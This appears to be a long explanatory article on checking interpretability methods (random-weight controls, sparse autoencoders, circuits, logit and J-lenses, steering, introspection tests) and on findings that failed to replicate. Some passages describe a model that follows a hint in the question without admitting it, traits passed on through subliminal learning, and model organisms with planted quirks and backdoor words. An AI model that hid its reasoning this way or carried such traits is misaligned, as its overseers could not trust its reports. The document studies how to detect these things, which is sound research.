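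$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

Twenty randomised models are just enough to reach a p-value below 0.05, since 1/21 is 0.048.

The paper tries this on three probing tasks, with 100 randomised models for each. On the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the randomised models. BERT may still encode sentiment. The probe's input was an average over each sentence's tokens, and a randomised model probably preserves enough information about which words appeared for the probe to detect sentiment from words like "awful". On parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the randomised models.

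The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. Other researchers had used success at this task as evidence that language models contain a map of the world. In Pythia-160M, the token embeddings alone explained about 45 percent of the variance. Passing them through random layers reduced this to about 38 percent by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the last layer the difference was around 25 standard deviations, but it was that large only because the 100 random versions scored almost the same as each other. So the model does learn something about geography beyond its embeddings, but much of the apparent map was already in them.

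The same control would suit a lens. GPT-2 uses one matrix to embed input tokens and score output tokens, and the residual stream carries the input vectors forward. Random attention would add an average of the vectors for earlier tokens, such as "Eiffel". A lens might therefore rank "Paris" or "France" fairly high even if no layer had learned anything, because their vectors resemble those of the prompt's tokens.

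Outperforming a random network is a weak test, as the paper says. It shows that training made a difference, but not that the researcher has described that difference correctly. The paper also exempts exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the most detailed test of SAEs against this kind of control. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on four altered versions:

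- a model with random weights that matched the trained ones in mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings and unembedding
- the model as it was before training began
- the trained model with a fresh random vector for each input token, so that "cat" had a different vector every time it appeared.

They then sampled 100 features from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B described each feature using examples of text that activated it. The same model then judged whether the tokens marked in further text fitted the description. The score was the AUROC, the probability that a correct example gets a higher rating than an incorrect one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

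On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained model and the first three altered versions overlapped. Only the version with fresh random vectors scored near chance. The random versions of the smallest models scored lower than the trained ones, which fits an earlier finding that this kind of score distinguishes trained one-layer transformers from random ones.

The contrast with the fresh random vectors suggests why random networks do so well. Even a random embedding gives "cat" the same vector every time, so an SAE can learn a feature that responds to "cat". Such a feature is easy to describe and easy to predict. Heap and colleagues checked how specific the features were by measuring the entropy of each feature's activation over tokens,

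$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is token $t$'s share of the feature's total activation. A feature that responds only to "cat" has zero entropy, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose with depth, as it should if later layers hold more abstract features. In the random models it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way.

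So the descriptions of the random networks' features could be accurate, but an accurate description of a feature doesn't show that the network learned it.

One reply is that the SAEs are finding real structure, which comes from the text. Suppose each input vector $x$ is a mixture of a few active concepts $z$ out of many, so that $x = Dz + \text{noise}$. A random layer $W$ turns this into

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\,\text{noise}$$

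which is still a mixture of the same few concepts. An SAE can recover them although the layer has learned nothing.

Heap and colleagues raise this explanation, but their toy experiments suggest it's incomplete. SAEs compressed sparse artificial data much more efficiently than Gaussian noise. After both had passed through an untrained two-layer network, the difference was much smaller, so the random network seems to have added sparse structure. Heap and colleagues leave open how much each cause contributes in a full transformer.

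This reply is a better defense of SAEs than of the score, because if the structure comes from the text, a high score on a trained model might come from the text too. Trained models may also beat the control more easily on other data. In earlier work on chess, SAEs recovered meaningful structure much better from trained models than from random ones, perhaps because a useful concept such as a knight fork doesn't correspond to anything sparse in the input. Heap and colleagues claim only that an average description score can't show whether SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones.

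### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

A circuit is a part of a network that can perform a task without the rest. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether finding different circuits for rare and common words means that the model handles them differently, using a task in which only the frequency of the words changed.

The model had to copy a repeated sequence, so after a prompt such as "A B C D … A B C", the correct next token is D. The team drew the tokens from four frequency bands, using only lower-case words and matching their lengths across bands. A fifth condition mixed the bands according to natural frequency. The team extracted 75 circuits, using five Pythia models and three independent samples per condition.

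The ACDC method treats the model as a graph whose edges carry signals between attention heads and feed-forward layers. It goes through the edges one at a time, replacing each edge's signal with the signal from a corrupted prompt and deleting the edge if the output hardly changes.

At first the circuits looked specialised. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from different bands shared only 37 percent of their combined edges. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were bigger and transferred better. In Pythia-1.4B, for example, circuits from the two rarer bands got 92 percent accuracy on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands got 72 percent on the rarer ones. The circuits were also not arbitrary, since each beat 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and deleting a circuit's edges reduced the model's accuracy to almost zero.

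Two comparisons overturned this reading. The first repeated the extraction within a band, using new samples of words. The second added the edges that appeared in only one condition's circuits to the edges that all five conditions shared, and measured the gain in accuracy on every condition.

| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain on own condition | Gain on other conditions |
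|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.122 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.304 | 0.282 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.450 | 0.434 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.513 | 0.485 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.756 | 0.733 |

Two circuits extracted separately from the same band of Pythia-1.4B overlap by only 38.5 percent. Changing the band lowers the overlap by about 2 percentage points, so circuits from the same band differ almost as much as circuits from different bands. This gap is small, though statistically reliable in every model. Without the repeated extractions, an overlap of 37 percent between bands would have looked like strong evidence of specialisation.

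Edges that supposedly belonged to one condition improved accuracy on the other conditions 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own, while the same number of random edges added only 1 to 3 points. Only about 1 percent of the condition-specific edges appeared in all three extractions. The edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters.

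The random-edge control couldn't have revealed any of this, because it tests whether a circuit matters for copying, and these circuits do. Testing the claim about specialisation, that a circuit matters more for its own band than for other bands, requires a comparison between bands.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a small example of how different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour. Two components, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 if either component is 1. A circuit with only A gives the same output as the model for both inputs, and so does a circuit with only B. Distinguishing them from the full model requires an intervention. For example, if A is forced to 1 when the input is 0, the model outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. The same redundancy affects ACDC on a larger scale. Once ACDC deletes one route, the other becomes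 necessary, so a small difference in the data can determine which one it keeps.

Circuits still had a small but significant advantage on their own condition in all five models, of 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to the use of signals from corrupted prompts, because it disappeared when they replaced those signals with zeros. That evidence is weak for the three largest models, whose accuracy fell almost to chance with zeros, leaving little room for a difference. With average signals, the advantage was no longer significant, but in those three models it was larger than with signals from corrupted prompts, at 0.048 to 0.069. The circuits may therefore still be slightly specialised.

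To check whether the method could have missed a large difference, the team trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue signalled that the model should copy from the prompt, and another that it should answer from a memorised table. Six models verifiably used different components for the two rules. In all six, the edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other, and circuits for different rules overlapped by 21 percent, compared with 79 percent for the same rule. This is a good positive control for complete separation, but it is weaker evidence on whether the method would detect partial separation.

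The main result also held on a second task, choosing "is" or "are" to agree with a subject. Condition-specific edges again transferred almost fully, although in Pythia-410M they had a small but significant advantage on their own band. The circuits for rare words were no longer bigger, and transfer was better from common to rare words in four of the five models, the reverse of the first task.

Token frequency did affect when the answer emerged. Under the logit lens, the output settled at 78 to 90 percent of the model's depth for low-frequency tokens and at 61 to 72 percent for high-frequency ones. Low-frequency tokens also settled later under the tuned lens. Anyone who compares lens scores at a fixed middle layer could mistake this delay for a difference in mechanism.

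### The J-lens against a word counter

Nanda expects the J-lens to give some false positives, so controls are important if people want to use it to detect hidden behaviour. A forum commenter reported testing this use on a model that sometimes followed a hint in the question without admitting it. The commenter knew the true label for each case and had fixed the analysis in advance. The Qwen2.5-7B lens came from a public collection fitted with *jacobian-lens*.

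The rival was TF-IDF, a decades-old way of turning a text into word counts. In its usual form, it gives word $w$ in document $d$ the weight

$$\text{tfidf}(w, d) = \text{count}(w, d) \times \log\frac{N}{N_w}$$

where $N$ is the number of documents and $N_w$ the number that contain the word. A classifier then learns which weighted words go with which label. It sees no activations, so a lens that can't beat it may only be reporting what the text already gives away.

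On held-out data, the lens scored 0.746 and TF-IDF, a word-counting baseline, scored 0.690. The difference was smaller than the margin the user had set in advance, so by that standard the result didn't establish that the lens was better, though it didn't rule that out either.

TF-IDF is a strong baseline for this kind of work. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared probes, TF-IDF and language-model monitors on seven tasks. On average, TF-IDF and all the probes did better than the language-model monitors, though the team warns that seven tasks is a small sample.

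The user's other result is harder to interpret because the comment doesn't name the metric. As a control, the user gave the lens versions of the questions without hints but kept the labels from the versions with hints. The lens scored 0.591, with an interval from 0.532 to 0.659, which the user describes as chance. If the metric is AUROC, chance is 0.5 and the whole interval lies above it, so the lens would be picking up something about the questions themselves, such as topics on which the model tends to follow hints. If it's plain accuracy and about 59 percent of the cases share one label, 0.591 is chance. Ivanova and colleagues used g-mean², which is usually the true positive rate times the true negative rate, and a coin flip scores 0.25 on that metric.

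The comment deserves some weight because the user set the threshold beforehand, reported missing it, and linked to the full numbers and the files needed to repeat the test. But it is still one person's summary of one model with one hidden behaviour. The control's interval extends about 0.06 in each direction, slightly more than the lens's lead over TF-IDF. Running TF-IDF on the questions without hints would help explain the lens's score on the control. If TF-IDF also scored about 0.59, the questions' wording would be a likely source of that score.

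## Published findings that did not hold on other models

A finding can pass every control on the model where it was first reported and still fail on another, just as J-lens swaps worked on Qwen3 but never on GPT-2. The original result may have been wrong, or it may have been right about one model but worded as if it covered many. The best way to tell is to fix any errors and rerun the original experiment on the original model. For one popular steering method, the original result turned out to be partly wrong and partly worded too broadly.

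### Steering methods on 36 models

Steering changes a model's behaviour while it runs by altering its activations or output scores instead of retraining it. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) re-tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. The original studies used only a handful of models.

The first method, DoLa, is built on the logit lens. It assumes that factual knowledge enters mainly in the later layers, so a true answer should gain more probability there than a false one. DoLa uses the logit lens to get a next-token distribution at each of several earlier layers. It picks the layer $P$ whose distribution $q_P$ differs most from the final one, $q_L$, and scores each plausible token $t$ by

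$$F(t) = \log \frac{q_L(t)}{q_P(t)}$$

A softmax should then turn these scores into probabilities. The original evaluation left it out and added up $F$ over the tokens of each answer, as if the scores were log-probabilities. Because the $F$ scores were all positive, every extra token raised an answer's total, which can't happen with log-probabilities because they are never positive. If each token scored 2, a five-token answer would beat a three-token answer by 10 to 6, regardless of which was true. On TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, this favored the right answer whenever it was the longest. Da Silva and colleagues raised the TruthfulQA score in the same way without DoLa, by adding a constant to the model's ordinary logits.

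The table shows TruthfulQA results for six of the ten models tested with DoLa. MC1 is the share of questions on which the model scores the single correct answer highest, and MC2 is the share of probability it gives to all the correct answers.

| Model | MC1, plain | MC1, DoLa | MC2, plain | MC2, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B, original scoring | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Llama 7B, corrected | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
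| Pythia 6.9B | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.46 |

The correction removed about half of the MC2 gain on Llama 7B, which belongs to the only model family in the original study. Some of the remaining gain depends on tuning $\alpha$, the threshold for which tokens count as plausible. At the original value of 0.1, the corrected MC1 score was at most 0.255, no better than the plain model's. It reached 0.32 only after a search over other values. The search kept the setting with the highest MC1, which favours DoLa, so the lack of any gain on most other models is more convincing.

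Only part of the Llama 7B gain came from the search. DoLa also raised that model's score on FACTOR, a second test of factual accuracy, from 58 to 63 percent. It lowered Pythia's score by 3 points and changed the other eight models' scores by at most a point. So the original result was inflated but partly real, and the real part was mostly specific to one model family.

The suggested reason is that the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers both stay low until the same layer, then jump together, so comparing the final layer with an early one can't separate them. But this evidence comes from the logit lens, which often can't read early layers, so knowledge might still build up gradually in a form the lens misses. DoLa would fail either way, because it reads the early layers through the same lens.

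The other two methods come from activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of a model into another. Given a few examples such as "France → Paris", a model will usually continue the pattern for a new country. A task vector is the residual stream vector from a prompt with such examples, and the experimenter uses it to replace the vector in a prompt without examples. A function vector is the sum of several attention heads' average outputs on prompts with examples, and the experimenter adds it to the residual stream without replacing what is there. If either vector encodes the task, the model should give the right answer without examples.

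Da Silva and colleagues tried this on 11 tasks. The table shows how many combinations of model and task reached a given fraction of the model's accuracy with five examples.

| Method | At least 50% | At least 75% | At least 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vectors, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

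Even the second row probably overstates accuracy. The search tried up to 64 combinations of head count and strength at every layer, scored each on only 50 word pairs, and kept the best. An accuracy of 80 percent on 50 pairs has a standard error of almost 6 points, so the best score from such a large search will often be higher than that combination's true accuracy.

The original claim about function vectors was that a small number of heads carry the task. In the re-test, this held for GPT-J, one of the original models, but not for transformers in general. On the capitals task, GPT-J reached nearly its best performance with 2 of its 448 heads. Mistral 7B needed 128 heads before the vector had much effect, and its performance kept improving up to 512. No difference in architecture explained the variation between models, so it's hard to know in advance which ones will respond to a function vector.

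An average can hide the same problem within a single model. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found that steering vectors built from seven kinds of prompt all worked on average but often had the opposite of the intended effect on individual samples.

### Injected thoughts in Claude and Llama

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tested whether a model can notice a change to its own activations. He recorded Claude's activations on "Tell me about" followed by a word, subtracted the average activations for other words, and added the resulting vector to the residual stream during a new conversation. In the prompt, he told the model that a researcher might be injecting a thought, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about.

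A response counted as a success only if it said there was an injected thought, named the right concept, reported the detection before mentioning the concept, and stayed coherent. The order matters because a steered model tends to talk about the concept anyway and could infer the injection from its own words. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 percent of the time. With no injection, none of the production models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials. Lindsey describes the ability as highly unreliable. Models without post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, showed no net ability.

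An independent researcher then ran the test on Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open Llama model, using the same four conditions. The model had no successes in 400 trials with an injection and no false positives in 80 trials without one. No injection strength produced coherent text that mentioned the concept. At low strengths the text was coherent but didn't mention it, and at high strengths the model named it repeatedly in nonsense. The researcher tentatively concluded that the ability comes from Anthropic's particular post-training in models as large as the top Claude models, and isn't a general property of post-trained models.

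The 400 trials covered only two concepts, "love" and "all caps", at five strengths and with two versions of the prompt, which leaves 20 trials for each combination. If the right combination had a true success rate of 20 percent, the chance of 20 failures in a row would be about 1 percent. But Claude seems not to notice some concepts even at strengths that work for others. If a fifth of concepts always worked and the rest never did, the chance of picking two that never work would be 64 percent, however many times the trials were repeated. Both concepts had worked on Claude, but they may not suit Llama. The researcher also ran a compressed 8-bit version of the model, which might have disturbed its activations.

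The choice of layer may matter even more. The main test used layer 84 of 126 because Claude did best two-thirds of the way through its layers, and further checks used layers 70, 90 and 100. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested the same Llama model with 821 concepts and found the effect in much earlier layers. Llama reported detecting 31.7 percent of injections at layer 30 but only 4.3 percent at layer 70. It named the right concept 12.9 percent of the time at layer 30 and 0.7 percent at layer 80. At 0.7 percent, 400 trials would produce about three correct answers, before the stricter conditions are applied. The failed attempt and the partial success are therefore compatible. Matching the original study's relative depth was reasonable, but it apparently put the injection where Llama's detection rate is lowest.

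Lederman and Mahowald got higher detection rates from Qwen3-235B, up to 53.9 percent. Neither model they tested gave a false positive without an injection. These rates exclude incoherent responses, so they aren't directly comparable with the 20 percent for Claude.

The paper argues that the models can detect that something is unusual but can't identify it. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8 percent of the time. The paper cites the lack of any relation between the wrong guesses and the injected concept as evidence, but this is partly a result of how the guesses were scored. The grader accepted any answer in the same semantic neighbourhood as correct, so a near miss such as "weather" for "lightning" was never counted as a wrong guess.

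Their other experiments don't have this problem. When they ended the injection where the prompt ended, Qwen's detection rate hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the concept much less often for injections in the later layers. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the response, while right ones came after 15 to 43 words, depending on the layer. Both results suggest that the model detects the injection first and identifies the concept later, helped by the continued steering.

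### How a bias towards yes imitates detection

A model could pass the detection part of the test without detecting anything. Let $d$ be the logit for "yes" minus the logit for "no". If those are the only two answers,

$$P(\text{yes}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

Without an injection, the model firmly answers no, so $d$ is well below zero. *Introspection or confusion?* points out that almost any disturbance will push a very negative $d$ towards zero, because noise makes the model less sure of its answer. If $d$ rises from −6 to −1, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.2 percent to 27 percent. The false positive rate stays near zero, so the increase looks like the model detecting the injection.

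The usual control is to inject the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer is no. Lindsey did this and found no increase in yes answers, but counting answers can miss a bias toward yes. Suppose that $d$, the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no", starts at −12 when the model is asked whether people can breathe underwater. The same rise of 5 as in the detection question takes $d$ to −7, where the probability of "yes" is still below 0.1 percent. Comparing the change in $d$ between the two questions would reveal the bias.

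*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) made that comparison on Llama 3.1 8B over 40 combinations of layer and strength. In one combination, the injection raised $d$ by 3.19 for the detection question and by 3.22 for the factual ones. The difference between the two increases averaged −0.01 over all 40, so a general bias explains the whole effect in this model. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) used the question "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" as a control on the instruction-tuned version of the model. It reports a correlation of 0.999 between the two questions but interprets its result as evidence against a bias. A near-perfect correlation seems to fit a shared bias at least as well.

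The 8-billion-parameter result doesn't show what happens in models 30 or 50 times larger. In Lederman and Mahowald's tests on simple factual questions, steering mostly made "no" more likely, so a general bias toward "yes" can't explain their results. A bias specific to this kind of prompt explains some of them. When they asked Qwen whether *another* model had received an injection, at many layers it said yes about as often as it did about itself, although it had no evidence either way. Even at one of the better layers, strong steering made it say 29 percent of the time that it could feel its hands, and 16.3 percent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It claimed to detect its own injected thoughts more often than that, so the bias probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but the remaining effect is smaller than the raw rates suggest.

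They also withdrew their conclusion, from an earlier version of the paper, that the gap between the first-person and third-person questions at early layers was a sign that Qwen had direct access to its own state. The third-person prompt was much longer, and when they put the first-person question into an equally long prompt, the detection rate dropped too.

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the activations of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, asked them whether anything had changed, and compared their answers with those from unaltered runs. The AUROC was 0.5007, and a statistical test put any hidden effect below 0.15 percentage points. The same procedure gave a score of nearly 1 on a model fine-tuned to report such changes, so it could have detected the ability. This makes the negative result more informative than the one for Llama 405B. That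 test had no such positive control, so it's hard to exclude a fault in the injection code.

One of the eight models, Qwen2.5-7B, always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its confidence in that answer fell after an intervention. Ferrara treats this as a sign of information that doesn't appear in the model's output. A general disturbance could equally have caused the drop.

These results count against the broader claim that any large assistant model can identify injected thoughts. They don't show that the original finding on Claude was false, because outsiders can't repeat that experiment and the tests on other models used different layers, scores and prompts. Training may matter more than size. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites a study in which light fine-tuning taught models to detect up to 95.5 percent of injections and name 71.2 percent of the concepts, with no false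 positives.

### Could the logit lens have shown token entanglement?

In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from seemingly unrelated training data. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a model to love owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and fine-tuned a second copy on those numbers. The second copy came to prefer owls too. In a follow-up, Zur and colleagues proposed that unrelated tokens have to share directions because a model has many more vocabulary tokens than residual stream coordinates. Raising the score of "owl" would then also raise the score of an "entangled" number such as 087, so that number would appear more often in the training data.

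Another independent researcher spent one night looking for this with the logit lens in Llama 3.2 1B. They took ten animals and the five numbers most entangled with each, according to Zur and colleagues' data. They measured how much a prompt to love the animal raised each token's logit at each layer, and fitted a slope across the layers. The average slope was 0.18 for the animals and 0.03 for the numbers. They described the numbers' slope as basically flat and came to suspect that entanglement doesn't cause subliminal learning, though they didn't consider the evidence conclusive.

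A nearly flat line is roughly what the theory predicts, however. Suppose the prompt adds $\delta$ times the unembedding vector $w_{\text{owl}}$ to the residual stream. Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens would show these changes:

$$\Delta z_{\text{owl}} = \delta\,\lVert w_{\text{owl}}\rVert^2 \qquad \Delta z_{087} = \delta\, w_{087}\cdot w_{\text{owl}}$$

If the unembedding vectors for the number and the animal have the same length, the number's slope is the animal's slope times the vectors' cosine similarity. Slopes of 0.03 for the number and 0.18 for the animal would need a similarity of only 0.17. The lens uses the same unembedding that supposedly causes entanglement, so it could have shown the effect, but the effect would be small, and the re-test included no estimate of its size. Computing the overlap from the model's unembedding would show whether it predicts each slope.

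The list of entangled numbers may also be wrong for this model. The re-test relied on the 1B and 8B versions of Llama having the same entangled tokens, but their unembeddings differ. If the list came from the larger model, we would learn little from a flat line for the smaller one.

Another observation from the same re-test is more damaging to the theory. The prompts raised or lowered all the number tokens together. For peacocks, the logits of all the numbers rose by around 9, while for octopuses even the most affected number fell by 0.06. A shift $c$ that all the numbers share has no effect on which number the model writes:

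$$P(i \mid \text{a number}) = \frac{e^{z_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Most of the apparent entanglement therefore can't affect data made only of numbers. The numbers that look most entangled may just be the highest of many random values, since the largest of 1,000 is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. But small differences could still matter, because a number whose logit rises by 0.5 more than the others' becomes about 1.6 times as frequent relative to them, and a model fine-tuned on many sequences might learn that difference.

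The re-test included no fine-tuning, so it couldn't show whether entangled numbers transmit the trait. Zur and colleagues report that subliminal learning stopped when the first model wrote only its more probable tokens, which removed the entangled ones. This is better causal evidence, but the restriction also removed every other improbable token. Only the explanation for subliminal learning is in doubt, not the effect itself. One could test the explanation by deleting the entangled numbers from one copy of the training data and equally rare numbers from another, then comparing models fine-tuned on each.

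### Test models that are easy to read

Researchers often test interpretability methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a quirk. Because they know what the quirk is, they can check whether a method finds it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked how much the result depends on how the model was trained to have the quirk.

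Researchers trained quirks into 61 versions of two models with about a billion parameters each. The quirks were belief in false facts about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They taught each quirk through chat transcripts, synthetic documents, or DPO on pairs of better and worse answers, each with and without unrelated text mixed in, for six methods in total. A seventh method mixed the quirk into the data for the model's original post-training, which is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise by accident. They adjusted the training so that, with few exceptions, models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

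The models still differed widely in how easy they were to read with the logit lens, the J-lens, steering or an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations). Models trained with the seventh method were usually among the hardest to read with steering and the oracle. No ranking of the training methods held across all the quirks, reading methods and base models. Mixing in unrelated text, which people had expected to hide a quirk, lowered the oracle's accuracy in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four.

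Distillation had a larger effect. The team also trained 96 student models on the outputs of other models that had a quirk. The oracle identified the quirk 41.1 percent of the time in directly trained models and 16.3 percent of the time in students. Among the students, the rate was 28.9 percent if the teacher had learned the quirk from transcripts and 5.6 percent if it had learned it through DPO. Someone who tested one oracle on the first group of students and an identical oracle on the second might think the first oracle was about five times better.

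The J-lens found backdoor words better than the logit lens in most of Petrowitsch and colleagues' settings, but they worked with fine-tuned models, and a backdoor that arose in some other way could be harder to find. Comparing two lenses on the same test model is still fair, but the result applies only to that model. Szablewski and colleagues kept each lens's best score from three layers, and the two lenses are the same at the last layer, so their results aren't a good test of the J-lens against the logit lens.

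The study used only harmless quirks and small models. Reshuffling the training data barely changed the scores, which suggests that chance in training isn't the cause, but the team checked this only on the cake quirk. That quirk was hard to read in most versions, so its scores had little room to vary.

### A reproduction that held, up to a point

Not every re-test ends badly. Chen and colleagues had used activation patching in 2024 to study how TAS-B, a small search model, judges whether a document matches a query. They appended a query word to a document, and a filler word to a second copy of it. They then copied activations from the first run into the second and measured how much of the difference in relevance score this restored:

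$$\text{impact} = \frac{\text{score}_{\text{patched}} - \text{score}_{\text{filler}}}{\text{score}_{\text{query word}} - \text{score}_{\text{filler}}}$$

If the scores are 80 with the filler, 84 with the query word and 83 after patching, the impact is 0.75. The paper concluded that the model stores a word's count at the positions where the word occurs, then moves it to a summary token called CLS. Four of the model's 72 attention heads seemed to do most of this computation.

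In *Interpreting Multilingual and Document-Length Sensitive Relevance Computations in Neural Retrieval Models*, Savolainen, Amjad and Petcu (2025) repeated the experiments on the original data and found the same four heads, with only slightly different numbers. When they tried Spanish and Chinese, the information again appeared first at the added word and later at CLS, but no individual head had much impact.

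The result that carried over to other languages is also the one the experiment was almost bound to produce. The two documents differ only in the added word, so all of the difference must be at that word before the first layer. It must all be at CLS by the end, because the model computes its relevance score from CLS alone. Only the route and timing in between could have varied. In English, other occurrences of the query word also had an effect, but in Spanish they had almost none.

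The original result about the four heads was correct, but it describes what the model does with a query word added to the end of an English document. When Savolainen and colleagues put the query word at the start instead, most heads had little impact, and three of the original four had the least of all.

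## How to check a lens against its released code

Savolainen and colleagues could tell where the four-heads finding stopped holding because they repeated the original experiment before changing anything. The same approach works for a lens, so the checklist below starts with code and matrices that other people have already used. Tests of the claim itself come after the tools are known to work.

| Step | Action | Pass | Meaning of a failure |
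|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write down the exact claim and the authors' own test of it | The note specifies which result would count against the claim | The experiment can't settle the claim |
| 2 | Run the released code with a released lens on a published example | Same top words, or the same number after rounding | Wrong model version, tokenizer, precision or token position |
| 3 | Fit a new matrix and compare it with the released one | As similar as sampling noise allows | A bug, or different settings |
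| 4 | Replace the released components with new ones, one at a time | The result stays the same | The latest replacement made the difference |
| 5 | Run the exact tests on the new code | Agreement up to rounding error | A bug in the decoding, derivatives or averaging |
| 6 | Fit on two separate halves of the text | Both lenses support the same conclusion | Too few prompts, or a few prompts that dominate |
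| 7 | Score a constant ranking | The lens clearly beats it | The score may reflect only common words |
| 8 | Read the top ten tokens on a few dozen prompts | They change with the prompt | Outliers, common words or a decoding error |
| 9 | Run controls, such as random weights and random directions | The effect mostly disappears | Something other than the claimed cause produces it |
| 10 | Repeat the test on a model known to show the effect | The effect appears | The test can't detect it, so a negative result elsewhere means little |
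| 11 | Swap the intermediate, then separately swap the answer | The intermediate swap works at layers where the answer swap doesn't yet | The two directions may simply overlap |

### The claim and a published example

For the J-lens, a testable claim might be that, on two-step questions the model answers correctly, it ranks the unstated intermediate answer in the top ten at an earlier layer than the logit lens does. The note should also fix the token position, the layers and the margin needed to support the claim.

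It should also identify the original. *JLence* set out to reproduce a J-lens blog post that had no public code. Its next-token scores for the two lenses at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B are within about a percentage point of the post's scores at layer 20. The layer numbers might differ only because one program counts from zero. The close scores are good evidence that the two programs agree with each other, but not that either agrees with Anthropic's.

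Outsiders can't reproduce the main numbers for Claude, but they can check the lens against a published readout on an open model. One example in Anthropic's *jacobian-lens* is a face drawn in keyboard characters. At the character for the nose, the lens shows "nose" in the middle layers, although the word isn't in the prompt. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of open models, runs the lens in a browser. A replicator can enter any prompt there and compare the top words with those from the same lens file on their own machine. If the words differ, the fitting can't be the cause, because both runs used the same matrix.

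The token position is easy to get wrong. Anthropic's sample code reads the prompt "The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is" at the second-to-last token, "boot", where one would expect the lens to show "Italy". At the last token, "is", the model may already represent the euro instead.

### What the repository and the released lenses contain

Anthropic's code fits the lens on open models, applies it, and draws an interactive grid with the top word at every layer and position. A notebook shows the whole process. Separate folders hold the prompts for the paper's experiments and the prompts for comparing lenses. Users have to supply the model and the text for fitting. Anthropic doesn't maintain the code or accept contributions, so any errors in it will probably stay there.

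The released code's defaults differ from the recipe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The code measures effects on the final block and skips the first 16 positions, while the paper's main lens used the penultimate layer and skipped none. Neither default is wrong, but a replicator has to change both to match the paper.

Released lenses differ in similar ways. The recipe for the eight J-lenses in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* is described as faithful to the paper. It uses the paper's target layer, but it skips the first four positions and averages over 25 prompts from the Pile instead of the paper's 1,000. *Qwen3-8B Jacobian Lens (jlens)* uses 1,000 prompts, like the paper, from a web-text collection called FineWeb, but keeps the code's defaults for the target layer and the skipped positions. Soon after the method came out, Neuronpedia's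 *jacobian-lens* page offered lenses for 36 models, the largest a 70-billion-parameter Llama. These lenses were made with Anthropic's library. According to *olmo-3-7b-jlens*, a planned set of lenses for later training stages of Olmo, Neuronpedia's release format includes the fitting settings and tables of how the fit converged.

It's worth reading a file's settings before using it. In the eight-model collection, the J-lens and the R-lens for each model sit in separate folders, but both files are called "lens.pt" and have the same format, so loading the wrong one would cause no error. Each file stores the model's name, the target layer, the skipped positions and the exact configuration, which a script can check automatically.

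Convergence figures need care as well. *jspace-lenses* offers a lens for a small DeepSeek coding model, fitted overnight on a laptop with 40 prompts. The relative change in the running average was about 0.05 at the end, which is easy to mistake for a 5 percent error. If $X_n$ is the matrix from prompt $n$ and $\bar J_n$ is the average so far, then

$$\bar J_n - \bar J_{n-1} = \frac{X_n - \bar J_{n-1}}{n}$$

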